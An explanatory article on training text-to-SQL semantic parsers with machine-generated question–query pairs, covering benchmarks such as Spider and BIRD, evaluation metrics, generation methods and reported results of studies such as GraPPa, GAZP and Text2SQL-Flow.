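# Training semantic parsers on generated data, and how the quality of the generated questions affects the result

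## What is semantic parsing, and why are its training examples generated?

Semantic parsing is the task of translating a sentence into a formal representation that a machine can execute or reason with. The sentence might be a question about a database or a request to a voice assistant, and the representation might be a database query, a logical formula or a few lines of code. The program that does this, a semantic parser, learns from examples that pair a sentence with its correct translation. Few people can write these pairs, and they write them slowly, so researchers increasingly use machines to write the sentence, the translation or both. Generated pairs can be wrong or use wording that no real user would, and researchers can find out how much either fault harms the parser only by running experiments.

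### A question, a database and a query

Semantic parsing is a kind of structured prediction whose output a machine can use directly, often by running it. In structured prediction, the output has several parts that depend on one another. When a system analyzes the grammar of a sentence, for example, a decision about one word limits the options for the others. Many machine-learning systems, such as spam filters, choose one label from a short list. Structured prediction has far too many possible outputs to list, so a system has to assemble its output piece by piece.

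Much of the research is on text-to-SQL, where the output is a query in SQL, the standard language for relational databases. For example, a small college database might have two tables, `teachers` and `courses`.

| teacher_id | name | department |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smith | History |
| 2 | Okafor | Physics |
| 3 | Lind | Physics |

| course_id | title | day | enrolled | teacher_id |
|---|---|---|---|---|
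| 101 | Ancient Rome | Friday | 40 | 1 |
| 102 | Modern Europe | Monday | 25 | 1 |
| 103 | Optics | Friday | 60 | 2 |
| 104 | Mechanics | Tuesday | 35 | 3 |

The tables, their columns and the link between them (the `teacher_id` column, which occurs in both) make up the schema. Suppose a user asks, "Which courses does Professor Smith teach?" A correct query is:

```sql
SELECT courses.title
FROM courses JOIN teachers ON courses.teacher_id = teachers.teacher_id
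WHERE teachers.name = 'Smith'
```

The query returns Ancient Rome and Modern Europe. To write it, a parser has to map "which courses" to the `title` column, drop "Professor", which is not part of the stored name, and join the two tables on `teacher_id`, which does not appear in the question. If the parser selects `courses.day` instead of `courses.title`, the query still runs but answers a different question.

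In their survey of the field, Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, write the task as

$$\hat{Q} = \arg\max_{Q} \Pr(Q \mid q, S)$$

where $q$ is the question, $S$ the schema and $\hat{Q}$ the parser's output, the query with the highest probability given both. The schema is an input because the same words call for different queries on different databases.

### How a parser learns

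Most recent parsers are language models. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or fragment of a word, given the text so far. It produces text, including SQL queries, by choosing one word or fragment after another. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of general writing and code, which is called pretraining, and then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples of one task. For text-to-SQL, each example contains a schema, a question and a reference query, and fine-tuning adjusts the model to make the reference query more probable given the schema and question.

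In research on generated pairs, however, "pretraining" usually means an early stage of training on pairs for the task itself. In *Learning to Synthesize Data for Semantic Parsing*, for instance, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021) pretrained a parser on generated question–query pairs and then fine-tuned it on the original human data. Part of their parser had already been pretrained in the general sense, so the word can apply twice to one system. The unambiguous name for the stage with generated pairs is "synthetic pretraining".

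Reinforcement learning works differently from both. The model writes its own queries, software runs them on the database, and a query that returns the right result earns a reward, which makes similar queries more likely in future. According to Dave and colleagues, this family of methods emerged in 2025 and now underlies many of the strongest systems on public leaderboards. Reinforcement learning still requires pairs, because the software needs a question with a reference query or a known answer to check whether a result is right.

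### What human pairs cost

Someone who writes a pair for the college database has to know SQL and know that `courses` stores a number instead of the teacher's name. Learning the layout takes a minute with two tables, but real databases may have hundreds, often with abbreviated column names.

Three human-written datasets recur in this research. GeoQuery, from 1996, contains questions about US geography, originally paired with programs in the logic programming language Prolog and later with SQL. Its reported size is either 877 or 880 questions. Spider and BIRD are much larger and cover many databases.

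| Dataset | Year | Questions with SQL | Databases | Average tables per database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery | 1996 | 877 | 1 | 6 |
| Spider | 2018 | 10,181 | 200 | 5.1 |
| BIRD | 2023 | 12,751 | 95 | 7.3 |

Eleven computer science students spent about 1,000 hours creating the Spider dataset (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). That is roughly six minutes per question, including the time spent collecting and building the databases. Students proficient in SQL wrote 20 to 50 questions for each database, a different annotator checked the queries, native English speakers corrected the questions, and the most experienced annotator did a final review. The students also had to agree on one way of writing each kind of query, because inconsistent queries for similar questions can hinder training.

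BIRD, which Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, took more work to build. They collected databases totalling 33.4 gigabytes from 37 professional fields and hired only annotators who had passed an exam. Two annotators independently wrote SQL for each question, and experts settled the cases where the two results differed. Many questions also needed a written note of outside knowledge, for example that the position "center" is stored as the letter C in a basketball database. Even with procedures like these, expert audits that Dave and colleagues cite found annotation errors in more than half of the items they examined from one subset of BIRD and one later benchmark.

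### Two ways to score a query

Execution accuracy is the share of predicted queries that return the same result as the reference query. For $N$ test questions, with $V_n$ the result of the reference query for question $n$ and $\hat{V}_n$ the result of the predicted one,

$$\mathrm{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\hat{V}_n = V_n)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the results agree and 0 if they do not. Exact set match involves no execution. The scoring script splits both queries into clauses, treats each clause as an unordered set of parts, and accepts the prediction only if all the sets agree.

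The two measures can disagree about a perfectly good query. Suppose the question is "What is the largest enrolment of any course?" and the reference query is the first of these, while the parser produces the second:

```sql
SELECT MAX(enrolled) FROM courses
SELECT enrolled FROM courses ORDER BY enrolled DESC LIMIT 1
```

Both return 60, so the prediction counts towards execution accuracy. Their clauses differ, so it fails exact set match.

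Execution accuracy can make the opposite error and count a wrong query as correct. If a user asks for courses with more than 50 students and the parser writes `enrolled >= 50` instead of `enrolled > 50`, the result is still correct if no course in the table has exactly 50, as is the case here. Exact set match detects this mistake but misses others. The version that Yu and colleagues defined for Spider doesn't compare names and numbers, so a query for Lind's courses would match the reference query for Smith's.

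Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, measured how often such errors occur. They took the predictions of 21 systems on Spider and ran each predicted query on a set of databases, chosen from random ones so that a nearly correct query would return a different result from the correct query on at least one. By this stricter test, a slightly adapted exact set match wrongly rejected 2.6% of predictions on average and 8.1% for the worst-affected system. Execution on Spider's original database alone wrongly accepted 6.5% on average, and 11% among the most complex queries. Yet it ranked the 21 systems in almost the same order as the stricter test did (a rank correlation of 0.98, against 0.91 for exact set match). Execution accuracy on Spider is therefore more reliable for comparing two parsers than for measuring how often either is right.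 Wrong queries should return the right result by chance less often on BIRD, whose databases average 549,000 rows against Spider's 2,000.

BIRD also leaves more room for improvement. Li, Hui and colleagues report that humans reach 92.96% execution accuracy on its test set, while the best published result that Dave and colleagues list is 81.67%.

### Familiar queries, new combinations and new databases

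A parser's score also depends on how the test questions relate to the training data. The easiest test uses kinds of query that appear in the training data. If the training set contains "Which courses does Professor Smith teach?", a parser can answer "What does Lind teach?" by reusing the same query with a different name.

A harder test is of compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues observe in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (2018) that a system trained on questions about what Professor Smith teaches and about which courses meet on Fridays should be able to handle a question about Smith's Friday courses. On the college database, the system would have to combine two known conditions in one `WHERE` clause.

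The usual division of GeoQuery into training and test sets did not properly test whether a parser could compose new queries. Once variables replace the names of places, the 877 questions need only 246 distinct queries, so a random division puts many of the same queries in both sets. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues divided the data again so that no query occurred in both. One neural parser's accuracy fell from 71% to 20%, and another's from 66% to 40%. They also built a system that could only choose a query template from the training set and fill in the names. It necessarily scored zero on the new division, but it scored 57% on the usual one, which means that more than half of that test required no composition.

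The third kind of test uses databases absent from training, so even the table and column names are new. A parser trained on the college database might be tested on a hospital's records. When Yu and colleagues divided Spider by database instead of at random, TypeSQL's exact-match score dropped from 33.0% to 8.2%. SQLNet's dropped only from 18.3% to 12.4%, which put it ahead of TypeSQL. Scores on Spider have since passed 90%, but the parser that does best on familiar databases may still not do best on new ones.

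Researchers who work with knowledge bases, which store facts as links between entities, draw the same distinctions. *Beyond I.I.D* (Gu, Sadler and colleagues, 2020) defines them by the schema items (classes, relations and functions) that a question requires. In the compositional test, every item a question requires appears in training, but its particular program does not. In the zero-shot test, at least one required item never appears in training.

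### From paid rewording to fully generated pairs

The harder tests add a second reason to generate data, besides cost, because they show that human datasets are too narrow. In *OMNISQL*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on the training sets of Spider and BIRD. It did well on those two benchmarks, but reached only 43.8% and 31.4% execution accuracy on ScienceBenchmark and EHRSQL, two datasets from specialised fields. GPT-4-Turbo, with no examples of the task in its prompt, scored 59.2% and 43.1% on the same datasets. The two models differ in much more than their exposure to Spider and BIRD, but the comparison does show that good scores on familiar benchmarks can carry over poorly to other datasets.

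An influential early answer to the shortage was to generate the programs by machine and have people supply only the wording. *Building a Semantic Parser Overnight* (Wang, Berant and Liang, 2015) began with a short word list that gave a plain phrase for each property in the database. The builder of a parser could write this list in about half an hour. A general grammar then combined the phrases into clumsy sentences and built the logical form for each one. On the college database, it might produce "course whose teacher is smith and whose day is friday". Paid online workers then reworded the sentences, for example changing "article that has the largest publication date" to "what is the newest published article?". Each reworded sentence kept its original logical form, so the workers didn't need to know the query language or the schema.

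One rewording took 28 seconds on average. The 18,032 responses for seven subject areas took about 140 hours of work and yielded 12,602 examples. The queries were simpler than Spider's, and the fast work led to errors. In a manual check of 20 examples per area, 17% of the utterances were inaccurate. One worker turned "player that has the least number of team" into "player with the lowest jersey number". The day before their submission deadline, the researchers tried the method on an eighth area, recipes. They started at midnight, collected rewordings while they slept, and by morning had a parser that answered 70.8% of its test questions correctly.

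Later work removed people from one step after another. WikiSQL, a 2017 dataset of 80,654 pairs about single Wikipedia tables, still relied on paid workers to reword generated questions. By 2020 researchers had built a version of the Overnight method that replaced the workers with an automatic paraphraser. The 2021 system of Wang, Yin and colleagues learned from human data how often each SQL construction occurs, generated new queries with similar frequencies, and used a language model to translate them into questions. In 2025 Li, Wu and colleagues released SynSQL-2.5M, for which language models wrote everything, including the 16,583 databases. It has 2,544,390 examples, about 200 times as many as BIRD, each with a question, a query and a step-by-step explanation of how to get from the question to the query.

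## How does a machine write a question and its program?

*Importance of Synthesizing High-quality Data for Text-to-SQL Parsing* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) sorts earlier generators by whether they write the program or the question first. Program-first systems write a query and then describe it in words. Question-first systems write a question and then look for a query that answers it. The remaining systems write both together, from rules that have a question half and a query half. The order affects which mistakes are likely and how much work people have to do beforehand.

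### Both together, from paired rules

A grammar, in this sense, is a set of rules for building long expressions out of short ones. A synchronous grammar builds two expressions in parallel. One of its rules might look like this:

```text
question:  what is the highest {number column} in {table}?
query:     SELECT MAX({number column}) FROM {table}
```

With `enrolled` and `courses` in the slots, the rule produces "what is the highest enrolled in courses?" and a query that answers it. The pair is correct as long as the person who wrote the rule matched the two halves correctly. But the wording is stiff, and the grammar can produce only the kinds of questions its writers thought of.

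Good rules also take skill to write. GraPPa, a well-known system of this type, relied on about 90 handwritten paired patterns. Yang, Xu and Cao (2021), in *Hierarchical Neural Data Synthesis for Semantic Parsing*, describe a three-way trade-off between how easy a generator is to build, how many kinds of query it covers and how often its pairs are right. A carefully designed synchronous grammar does well on coverage and correctness but requires linguistic expertise. Extracting paired rules from existing examples with software takes less effort and keeps the pairs precise, but the resulting grammar covers fewer kinds of query. Sterbentz, Cushing and colleagues (2026), in *RingSQL*, reduce the work by using templates that fit any database and a language model that rewords the stiff questions the templates produce.

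### Why describing a program may be easier than writing one

A program-first system needs rules only for the programs, because a language model writes the questions. For SQL, the grammar is already known. Li and colleagues, who generated SynSQL-2.5M in this order, argue that turning SQL into a question is more accurate and less ambiguous than the reverse because natural language is so flexible. "Which courses does Professor Smith teach?", "What does Smith teach?" and "List Smith's courses" all describe the same query correctly. A query has much less room for variation, because one wrong column or missing join can change the result. Questions can also be vague. "Who teaches the most?" could refer to courses or to students, and a model that starts from the question has to guess which to count, whereas a query already specifies it.

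In *Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation*, Josifoski, Šakota and colleagues (2023) make the same argument for structured outputs in general. Their task was to extract facts from a text and write them with the exact names used in the Wikidata knowledge base. GPT-3.5 models could not do this directly because they had not learned those names, but they could write a text that expressed a given set of facts. Starting from the facts also let the researchers choose how often each type of fact occurred. In the largest existing dataset for the task, half of the types occurred 34 times or fewer. In the generated training data, even the rarest type occurred 65 times.

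*DSQG-Syn* (Duan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for both directions on OncoMX, a cancer research database with 25 tables. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o wrote queries that returned the right result for 43% and 48% of the test questions. In the other direction, the paper's system wrote questions for the reference queries, and human experts judged 87% of the questions accurate (GPT-4o, as a judge, accepted 84%). The comparison probably overstates the advantage of writing questions, because a judge may accept a question with a small error, while a similar error in a query can make it return the wrong result. Both models are also old, and newer ones write much better SQL, so the gap may well have narrowed.

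Turning a program into a question is the easier direction, but Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data Augmentation with Hierarchical SQL-to-Question Generation* that a complex query is still difficult to express exactly in a single question. Their system therefore splits the query into clauses, translates each clause separately and joins the results into one question. This works because a query with a new overall pattern usually consists of clauses whose patterns are already in the training data.

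### What question-first generation gains

The main benefit is that the questions are more likely to be worth asking. A program-first generator that picks columns at random can write a query that runs but has no use. In an ice hockey example that Duan and colleagues attribute to the method of Zhao and colleagues, the query takes the difference between a height ID and a player ID, multiplies it by the player's height, and sums the result over all players from Sweden. Duan and colleagues' own question-first system generated a question about which player had the most points in the 2000–2001 playoffs.

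Yang, Xu and Cao built a system of this type before large language models were widely available. It has three components, all trained on Spider. The first chooses a few columns from a database, for example `captain.name` and `captain.age`. The second, a version of the language model T5, turns the columns into questions, such as "What is the name of the youngest captain?" The third is an ordinary parser, which writes the SQL. The system produced 44,785 new pairs from Spider's 7,000 training pairs. The number of distinct column combinations rose from 1,251 to 11,398, but the number of distinct query structures rose only from 267 to 343. The new questions were therefore mostly familiar kinds of question about combinations of columns that the human annotators had not used.

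The weak point is the parser. For the youngest captain, the paper prints this query:

```sql
SELECT captain.name FROM captain ORDER BY captain.age
```

The program returns the names of all the captains, youngest first, although the correct answer is one name. A new parser trained on this pair learns the old parser's mistake.

Duan and colleagues combine the two orders to avoid this problem. Their system first prompts GPT-3.5 for questions, using the schema, keywords from the field and nine question types, such as sorting or combining tables. It then selects the relevant tables and writes several query skeletons for each question. A skeleton is a query with blanks for the names and values. GPT-3.5 got the skeleton right 67% of the time, compared with 43% for the full query. The system fills in each skeleton to make complete queries, writes a new question from each query, and keeps only the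 pairs whose new question is close in meaning to the original.

### A grammar that learns from examples

The 2021 system of Wang and colleagues is a good example of program-first generation, because each of its parts is simple enough to follow in detail. Let $x$ be the question, $y$ the query and $d$ the database. The system generates pairs with probability

$$q(x, y \mid d) = q(y \mid d)\, q(x \mid y, d)$$

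The first factor is the probability of choosing the query for this database, and the second is the probability of wording it as the question $x$. A separate model handles each factor.

For the queries, the researchers used a probabilistic context-free grammar, which is a grammar with a probability attached to every rule. A rule $A \to s$ replaces a symbol $A$ with a sequence $s$, and the generator keeps replacing symbols until it has a complete query. The probability of a rule comes from counting:

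$$q(A \to s) = \frac{n(A \to s)}{\sum_{s'} n(A \to s')}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times a rule occurs in the training queries, and the sum in the denominator covers every rule that could replace the same symbol. The probability of a whole query is the product of the probabilities of its rules.

Take the query `SELECT MAX(enrolled)` on the college database. It has no `FROM` clause because this example follows the paper's simplified grammar. Suppose there are 100 training queries, with the following invented counts. The symbol `agg` stands for a column with an optional function such as `MAX`.

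| Step | Rule | Count | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sql → select | 40 of 100 | 0.40 |
| 2 | select → agg | 80 of 100 | 0.80 |
| 3 | agg → agg_type, column | 120 of 120 | 1.00 |
| 4 | agg_type → Max | 24 of 120 | 0.20 |
| 5 | column → enrolled | 45 of 180 | 0.25 |

The totals differ because some symbols occur more than once in a query. Twenty of the queries select two columns, which makes 120 selected columns, and the other 60 columns are in the conditions of the 60 queries that have one. The probability of the query is

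$$0.40 \times 0.80 \times 1.00 \times 0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.016$$

so the generator would produce it about 16 times in every 1,000 samples.

The grammar treats the choice of function and the choice of column as independent, so it cannot rule out senseless combinations. Suppose that `title` accounts for 54 of the 180 columns, a probability of 0.30. By the same arithmetic, `SELECT MAX(title)`, which returns the last title in alphabetical order, has a probability of 0.0192. It is more likely than the query for the largest enrolment, even if nobody in the training data ever asked for the maximum of a title. This independence also makes the method useful, because the generator can combine parts that never occurred together in training.

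The second model, BART, is a pretrained language model that takes one text as input and writes another. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on the human pairs, with the SQL as input and the question as output. Both models had to learn from little data, because a generator that needed as many examples as a parser would be of no use. The first learns by counting, which needs few examples, and BART could already write fluent English.

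In principle, the generator could do the parsing itself. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a query given a question is

$$q(y \mid x, d) = \frac{q(x, y \mid d)}{\sum_{y'} q(x, y' \mid d)}$$

but the denominator requires a sum over every possible query, which is not feasible to compute. Instead, the researchers drew a large number of pairs from the generator and trained a separate parser, RAT-SQL, on them. Pretraining on enough samples teaches the parser to approximate the formula. They then fine-tuned it on the human data. They chose three generated pairs per human pair for GeoQuery and six for Spider, after trying ratios from one to twelve. For Spider, they built a separate grammar for each of the 146 training databases but a single BART model for all of them.

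### What the generated pairs added

The researchers compared the full method with the parser alone and with two weakened versions. One gave every rule for a symbol the same probability. The other used BART with random initial values, so it had to learn English from the human pairs alone. The query split is the stricter division of GeoQuery by Finegan-Dollak and colleagues. All scores are percentages, and the first three columns show execution accuracy.

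| Version | GeoQuery, usual split | GeoQuery, query split | Spider | Spider, exact set match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser alone | 70.9 | 49.5 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| With synthetic pretraining | 74.6 | 62.1 | 72.5 | 71.8 |
| Without learned rule probabilities | 72.4 | 54.8 | 72.3 | 71.4 |
| Without BART's pretraining | 71.5 | 53.9 | 70.8 | 70.6 |

The largest gain, 12.6 points, was on the query split. It fell to 5.3 points without learned rule probabilities and to 4.4 without BART's pretraining. On Spider, BART's pretraining accounted for 1.7 points of the 3.1-point gain, but the learned probabilities changed the result by only 0.2 points, or about two questions out of 1,034. A model that writes better questions therefore helped on both datasets, while realistic query frequencies clearly helped on only one.

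The 12.6-point gain on the query split probably overstates the improvement in compositional generalisation. The sampled queries covered about 15% of that split's test queries, which Wang and colleagues offer as a partial explanation for the gain. The generator produced these queries without access to the test set, so this is a legitimate way for it to help, but a parser already trained on a query does not have to compose it from parts. The paper gives no separate score for the other 85%, so it is impossible to tell how large the overstatement is.

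The gain on Spider did not carry over to a stronger parser. When Yang, Xu and Cao added the same generated pairs to the training data of the DT-Fixup parser, its exact-match score went from 75.0% to 75.1%, and its execution accuracy fell from 74.6% to 73.5%. The better parser may have had less to learn from the pairs. The training procedure may also explain the result, because Yang, Xu and Cao describe training on generated and human pairs at the same time, which Wang and colleagues had found harmful in their early experiments.

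### Senseless programs and wrong questions

Wang and colleagues print several pairs from GeoQuery that went wrong, and the errors are of two kinds. Some come from the grammar:

```sql
SELECT state_name FROM city WHERE population = "mississippi"
```

The generator chose the column `population` and the value "mississippi" separately, and together they make no sense. BART translated the query as "What are the names of all cities in the state of Mississippi?" Because this question is reasonable, the pair is worse as training data: the parser learns to look for a state's name in the population column.

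In the other kind of error, BART mistranslates a query that is itself fine. One query selects the capitals of states where `population = 15000`. BART's question is about states with a "population of 150000 or more", which adds a zero and changes an exact match into a minimum. The problem may be more common than the paper suggests. One of the examples it presents as good has a query about rivers that pass through New York. The other values in that column are states, but BART's question refers to New York city.

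Zhao and colleagues found similar faults in the queries that this method generated for Spider, such as `SUM(student.name)`, which tries to add up names. Their remedy was to take query templates from the human data and record what type of column belongs in each slot, so that a sum can only apply to numbers. They also made it unlikely that a query would combine distant tables. After the first column $c$, a candidate column $z$ from another table gets the weight

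$$w(z) = \frac{1}{\gamma^{\delta_c(z)}}$$

where $\delta_c(z)$ is the smallest number of joins that connects the two tables, and $\gamma$ is 5. A column one join away has a fifth of the weight of a column in the same table, and a column three joins away has 1/125. For one template with two columns, random choice had produced a query that linked four tables to find the club of a player ranked third. With the weights, the same template produced a query that looked up a club's ID by its name.

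### How large language models changed the procedure

A researcher can ask a large language model, in ordinary English, for a complete pair, without a grammar or a specially trained translator. Yang, Hui and colleagues did this in *Synthesizing Text-to-SQL Data from Weak and Strong LLMs* (2024) to train a parser called SENSE. They showed GPT-4 two random examples from Spider and asked for another at a given level of difficulty. GPT-4 picked a subject area, avoiding overused ones such as universities and airlines, and invented a set of tables. It then wrote a question about them before writing the SQL, so this is question-first generation. The method produced 8,216 pairs on 503 databases, or about 16 pairs per database, compared with 50 in Spider and 137 in BIRD. The queries contain slightly more joins than those in BIRD. Li and colleagues object that GPT-4 is expensive and that the SQL it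 writes for its own questions may be wrong.

SENSE also makes use of wrong SQL. After fine-tuning CodeLlama, an open language model for code, on the GPT-4 pairs together with Spider and BIRD, the researchers had a much smaller model write queries for questions with known answers. Software ran each query and marked it as right or wrong. A second round of training then maximised the average of

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

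where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ a right query, $y_l$ a wrong one, $p_\theta$ the model in training and $p_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference model. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the reference. The expression grows as right queries become more probable relative to wrong ones.

The 13-billion-parameter version of SENSE scored 55.5% on BIRD's development set, compared with 22.9% for CodeLlama without fine-tuning. The training round that used wrong queries added 2.6 points. How much GPT-4's pairs added is much less clear, because the scores listed for SENSE without them are identical to those of CodeLlama before any fine-tuning. That model had not trained on Spider or BIRD either, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the generated pairs from that of the human ones.

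Cai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2SQL-Flow*, used a large model in the program-first order, and began with existing human queries instead of a blank page. The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4o rewrites a query from Spider, BIRD or the hospital dataset EHRSQL in one of six directions: different values, a different structure, a different business purpose, more complexity, more advanced SQL features or better performance.
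2. The database tries to plan how it would run the new query, using the SQL command `EXPLAIN`. If it cannot, the system discards the query.
3. GPT-4o writes several questions for the query, each in a style chosen at random from eleven, including formal, colloquial, vague and metaphorical. The system keeps the question that fits the query best.
4. A language model judges whether the question and the query express the same intent, and the system drops the pairs that fail.
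5. A language model writes out the reasoning that leads from the question to the SQL. The system accepts the reasoning only if the query at the end returns the same result as the one from step 1.

On the college database, a query for the titles of Friday courses might gain complexity like this:

```sql
SELECT title FROM courses
WHERE day = 'Friday'
  AND enrolled > (SELECT AVG(enrolled) FROM courses)
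```

A matching question would be "Which Friday courses have more students than average?" Its query contains another query, as do only 7% of BIRD's training queries but 36% of their expanded versions. The method produced 75,386 pairs.

Cai and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on these pairs and on an equally large random sample of SynSQL-2.5M.

| Training data | Spider (development) | BIRD (development) | EHRSQL |
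|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 73.4 | 50.9 | 24.3 |
| SynSQL sample | 80.7 | 53.2 | 34.6 |
| Text2SQL-Flow | 83.4 | 56.8 | 53.7 |

The expanded pairs did better on all three benchmarks, with by far the largest advantage on EHRSQL. But their starting queries came from the training sets of these same benchmarks, whereas SynSQL's databases were invented, so the advantage may be due more to similarity to the test than to the quality of the pairs. The gain on BIRD also disappears when the model writes eight answers and a majority vote picks one. With voting, the model scored 61.3% before fine-tuning and 61.0% after.

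In smaller experiments, Cai and colleagues varied the procedure. The choice of language model mattered fairly little on Spider's development set, where accuracy with 1,000 generated pairs was 80.9% using GPT-3.5 and 81.2% using GPT-4o. GPT-4o had a clearer lead on BIRD (54.1% against 51.6%). Leaving out the written reasoning lowered accuracy on Spider the most, from 81.7% to 75.5%, which is below the 78.3% of a model trained only on the original queries. Much of the benefit of generated pairs may therefore come from the written reasoning that accompanies them.

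Better language models still write senseless programs. `EXPLAIN` only establishes that a database can run a query, and SQLite, a common database system, would accept `population = "mississippi"`. *SemanticAgent* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example, `AVG(CDSCode)`, which averages the identification numbers of Californian schools. In its system, a language model first writes notes on what each column means and which operations suit it. The model then writes a question with its reasoning, followed by the SQL, and a checking step compares the result with the notes and repairs any errors it finds.

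## How are generated pairs used in training, and how much do they add?

Researchers use generated pairs in four main ways. They train the parser on generated pairs first and on human pairs afterwards, which is called synthetic pretraining. They also mix the two kinds in one round of training, train on generated pairs alone, or use generated pairs as practice problems for reinforcement learning.

### Why the order can matter

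A parser that trains on a mixture minimises its average error over all the pairs. With $n_g$ generated pairs and $n_h$ human pairs, that average is

$$L_{\text{mix}}(\theta) = \frac{n_g L_g(\theta) + n_h L_h(\theta)}{n_g + n_h}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parser's adjustable weights, and $L_g$ and $L_h$ are its average errors on the generated and human pairs. With six generated pairs for every human pair, the ratio that Wang and colleagues chose for Spider, the human pairs have a weight of only one seventh.

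Suppose that in the generated pairs for the college database, questions about "the courses" are always paired with queries that return `course_id`, while human annotators return `title`. If the two sets are mixed, the parser cannot match both, and six out of seven examples use `course_id`. If the human pairs come last, the final stage uses only $L_h$, and the parser can switch to `title`. It will probably keep most of what the human pairs do not contradict, such as how to join the two tables. Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that mixing did harm, which fits this explanation, but they published no figures for those experiments.

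### GraPPa: pretraining the encoder

*GraPPa* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used generated pairs at an even earlier point in training. Parsers of that period had an encoder, which turned the question and the column names into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which wrote the SQL query from those numbers. *GraPPa* used its generated pairs to train only the encoder.

The researchers matched each of their 90 or so query patterns with about four question patterns, and filled in the blanks with names and values from real tables. This produced 475,000 question-query pairs, most of them about Wikipedia tables. For each pair, the encoder had to predict which of 254 possible roles each column played in the query. For the question "What is the average enrolled for each day?", it should predict that the query selects and groups by `day`, averages `enrolled` and does not use `title`.

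Yu and colleagues mixed in 391,500 human-written texts about tables, without their answers or queries, to keep the encoder from getting too used to the stiff wording of the generated questions. The encoder practised guessing hidden words in these texts, the same task used to train RoBERTa, the model it started from. The whole stage took less than ten hours on eight graphics processors. They then attached the encoder to the RAT-SQL parser and trained it on Spider's human-written pairs as usual. The scores are for exact set match, in percent.

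| Encoder | Spider (development) | Spider (test) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | 69.6 | not reported |
| With human text | 71.1 | not reported |
| With generated pairs | 73.6 | 67.7 |
| With both | 73.4 | 69.6 |

On the development set, generated pairs alone did as well as generated pairs combined with the human text. On the test set, adding the human text raised the score by 1.9 points, so it may have helped with databases that the researchers had not used while developing the system.

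The benefit was smaller on other datasets. Accuracy rose from 50.9% to 52.7% on WikiTableQuestions, which gives answers but no programs. On WikiSQL it rose only from 90.6% to 90.8%, though the gain was larger when the researchers withheld most of the human training data. The researchers took all their patterns from Spider, which probably explains part of the difference. Longer pretraining did not help and sometimes lowered accuracy. The best Spider result came after only five passes through the data.

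Yu and colleagues argue that pretraining avoids the harm other researchers found when they mixed generated and human pairs. But they did not try mixing their own pairs into the parser's training data, so GraPPa is evidence that pretraining works but does not show whether mixing would have been worse.

### GAZP: pairs for the database that users will query

One of the studies that Yu and colleagues cite for that harm is Zhong, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Grounded Adaptation for Zero-shot Executable Semantic Parsing*. Their method, GAZP, generates pairs for the very database on which the parser will have to work. A hospital that wanted to use a parser trained on Spider would supply its own database, but no questions about it. The procedure has five steps:

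1. Draw a query template from the human training data, with common templates more likely. A template might select one text column where another equals some value.
2. Fill the template with random columns of the right types and a value stored in the new database. Discard the query if it fails or returns nothing.
3. Turn the query into a question, using a model trained on the human pairs in reverse.
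4. Have the existing parser translate the question back into SQL. Keep the pair only if this query returns the same result as the original one. This is a round-trip check.
5. Retrain the parser on the human pairs and the surviving pairs together.

Zhong and colleagues generated 100,000 pairs for each benchmark and kept between 34,000 and 45,000. They checked 60 generated pairs by hand and judged 51 correct. They tested the method on Spider and on two datasets of conversations, Sparc and CoSQL, in which a question can depend on the previous one. The table shows execution accuracy on the development sets.

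| Training data | Spider | Sparc | CoSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 55.4 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| Plus pairs for the new databases, checked | 59.2 | 47.8 | 38.8 |
| Plus pairs for the new databases, unchecked | 52.3 | 40.0 | 30.8 |
| Plus pairs for the training databases, checked | 52.1 | 45.2 | 34.3 |

The checked pairs for the new databases added between 2.2 and 3.8 points, and the benefit levelled off after 30,000 to 40,000 pairs. The gains on the official test sets of Sparc and CoSQL were smaller, about one point each. Without the check, the same method lowered scores on all three datasets. A stricter check, which required the parser to recover the identical query, raised execution accuracy on Spider by less than the ordinary check did, to 56.9%. It raised exact match by more, from 56.8% to 61.6%, compared with 59.1% for the ordinary check.

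A practical drawback of GAZP is having to retrain the parser for each new database. One training run took about 16 hours on a single graphics processor, even with a small parser.

### Did pairs for the training databases help or harm?

The last row of the table shows what happened when Zhong and colleagues generated pairs for databases that the parser had already trained on. These pairs lowered accuracy on Spider and CoSQL and raised it slightly on Sparc. They concluded that the parser had overfitted to the training databases. A year later, Wang and colleagues gained 3.1 points on Spider from the same kind of pair. They noted the contradiction and attributed it to the order of training, since GAZP mixed the generated pairs with the original ones and they did not.

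This explanation is fairly plausible, given how the two studies compare in other respects. They used similar amounts of generated data, about 40,000 pairs in GAZP and 42,000 in the later study. Filtering cannot be the reason, because GAZP's pairs had passed the round-trip check, while Wang and colleagues used theirs unfiltered. The later study did have a better question writer, whereas GAZP's could produce "what are the name of higher?" for a query that lists high-school students. But when Wang and colleagues removed the pretraining from their question writer, the pairs still added 1.4 points, so even poor questions did no overall harm when the human pairs came last.

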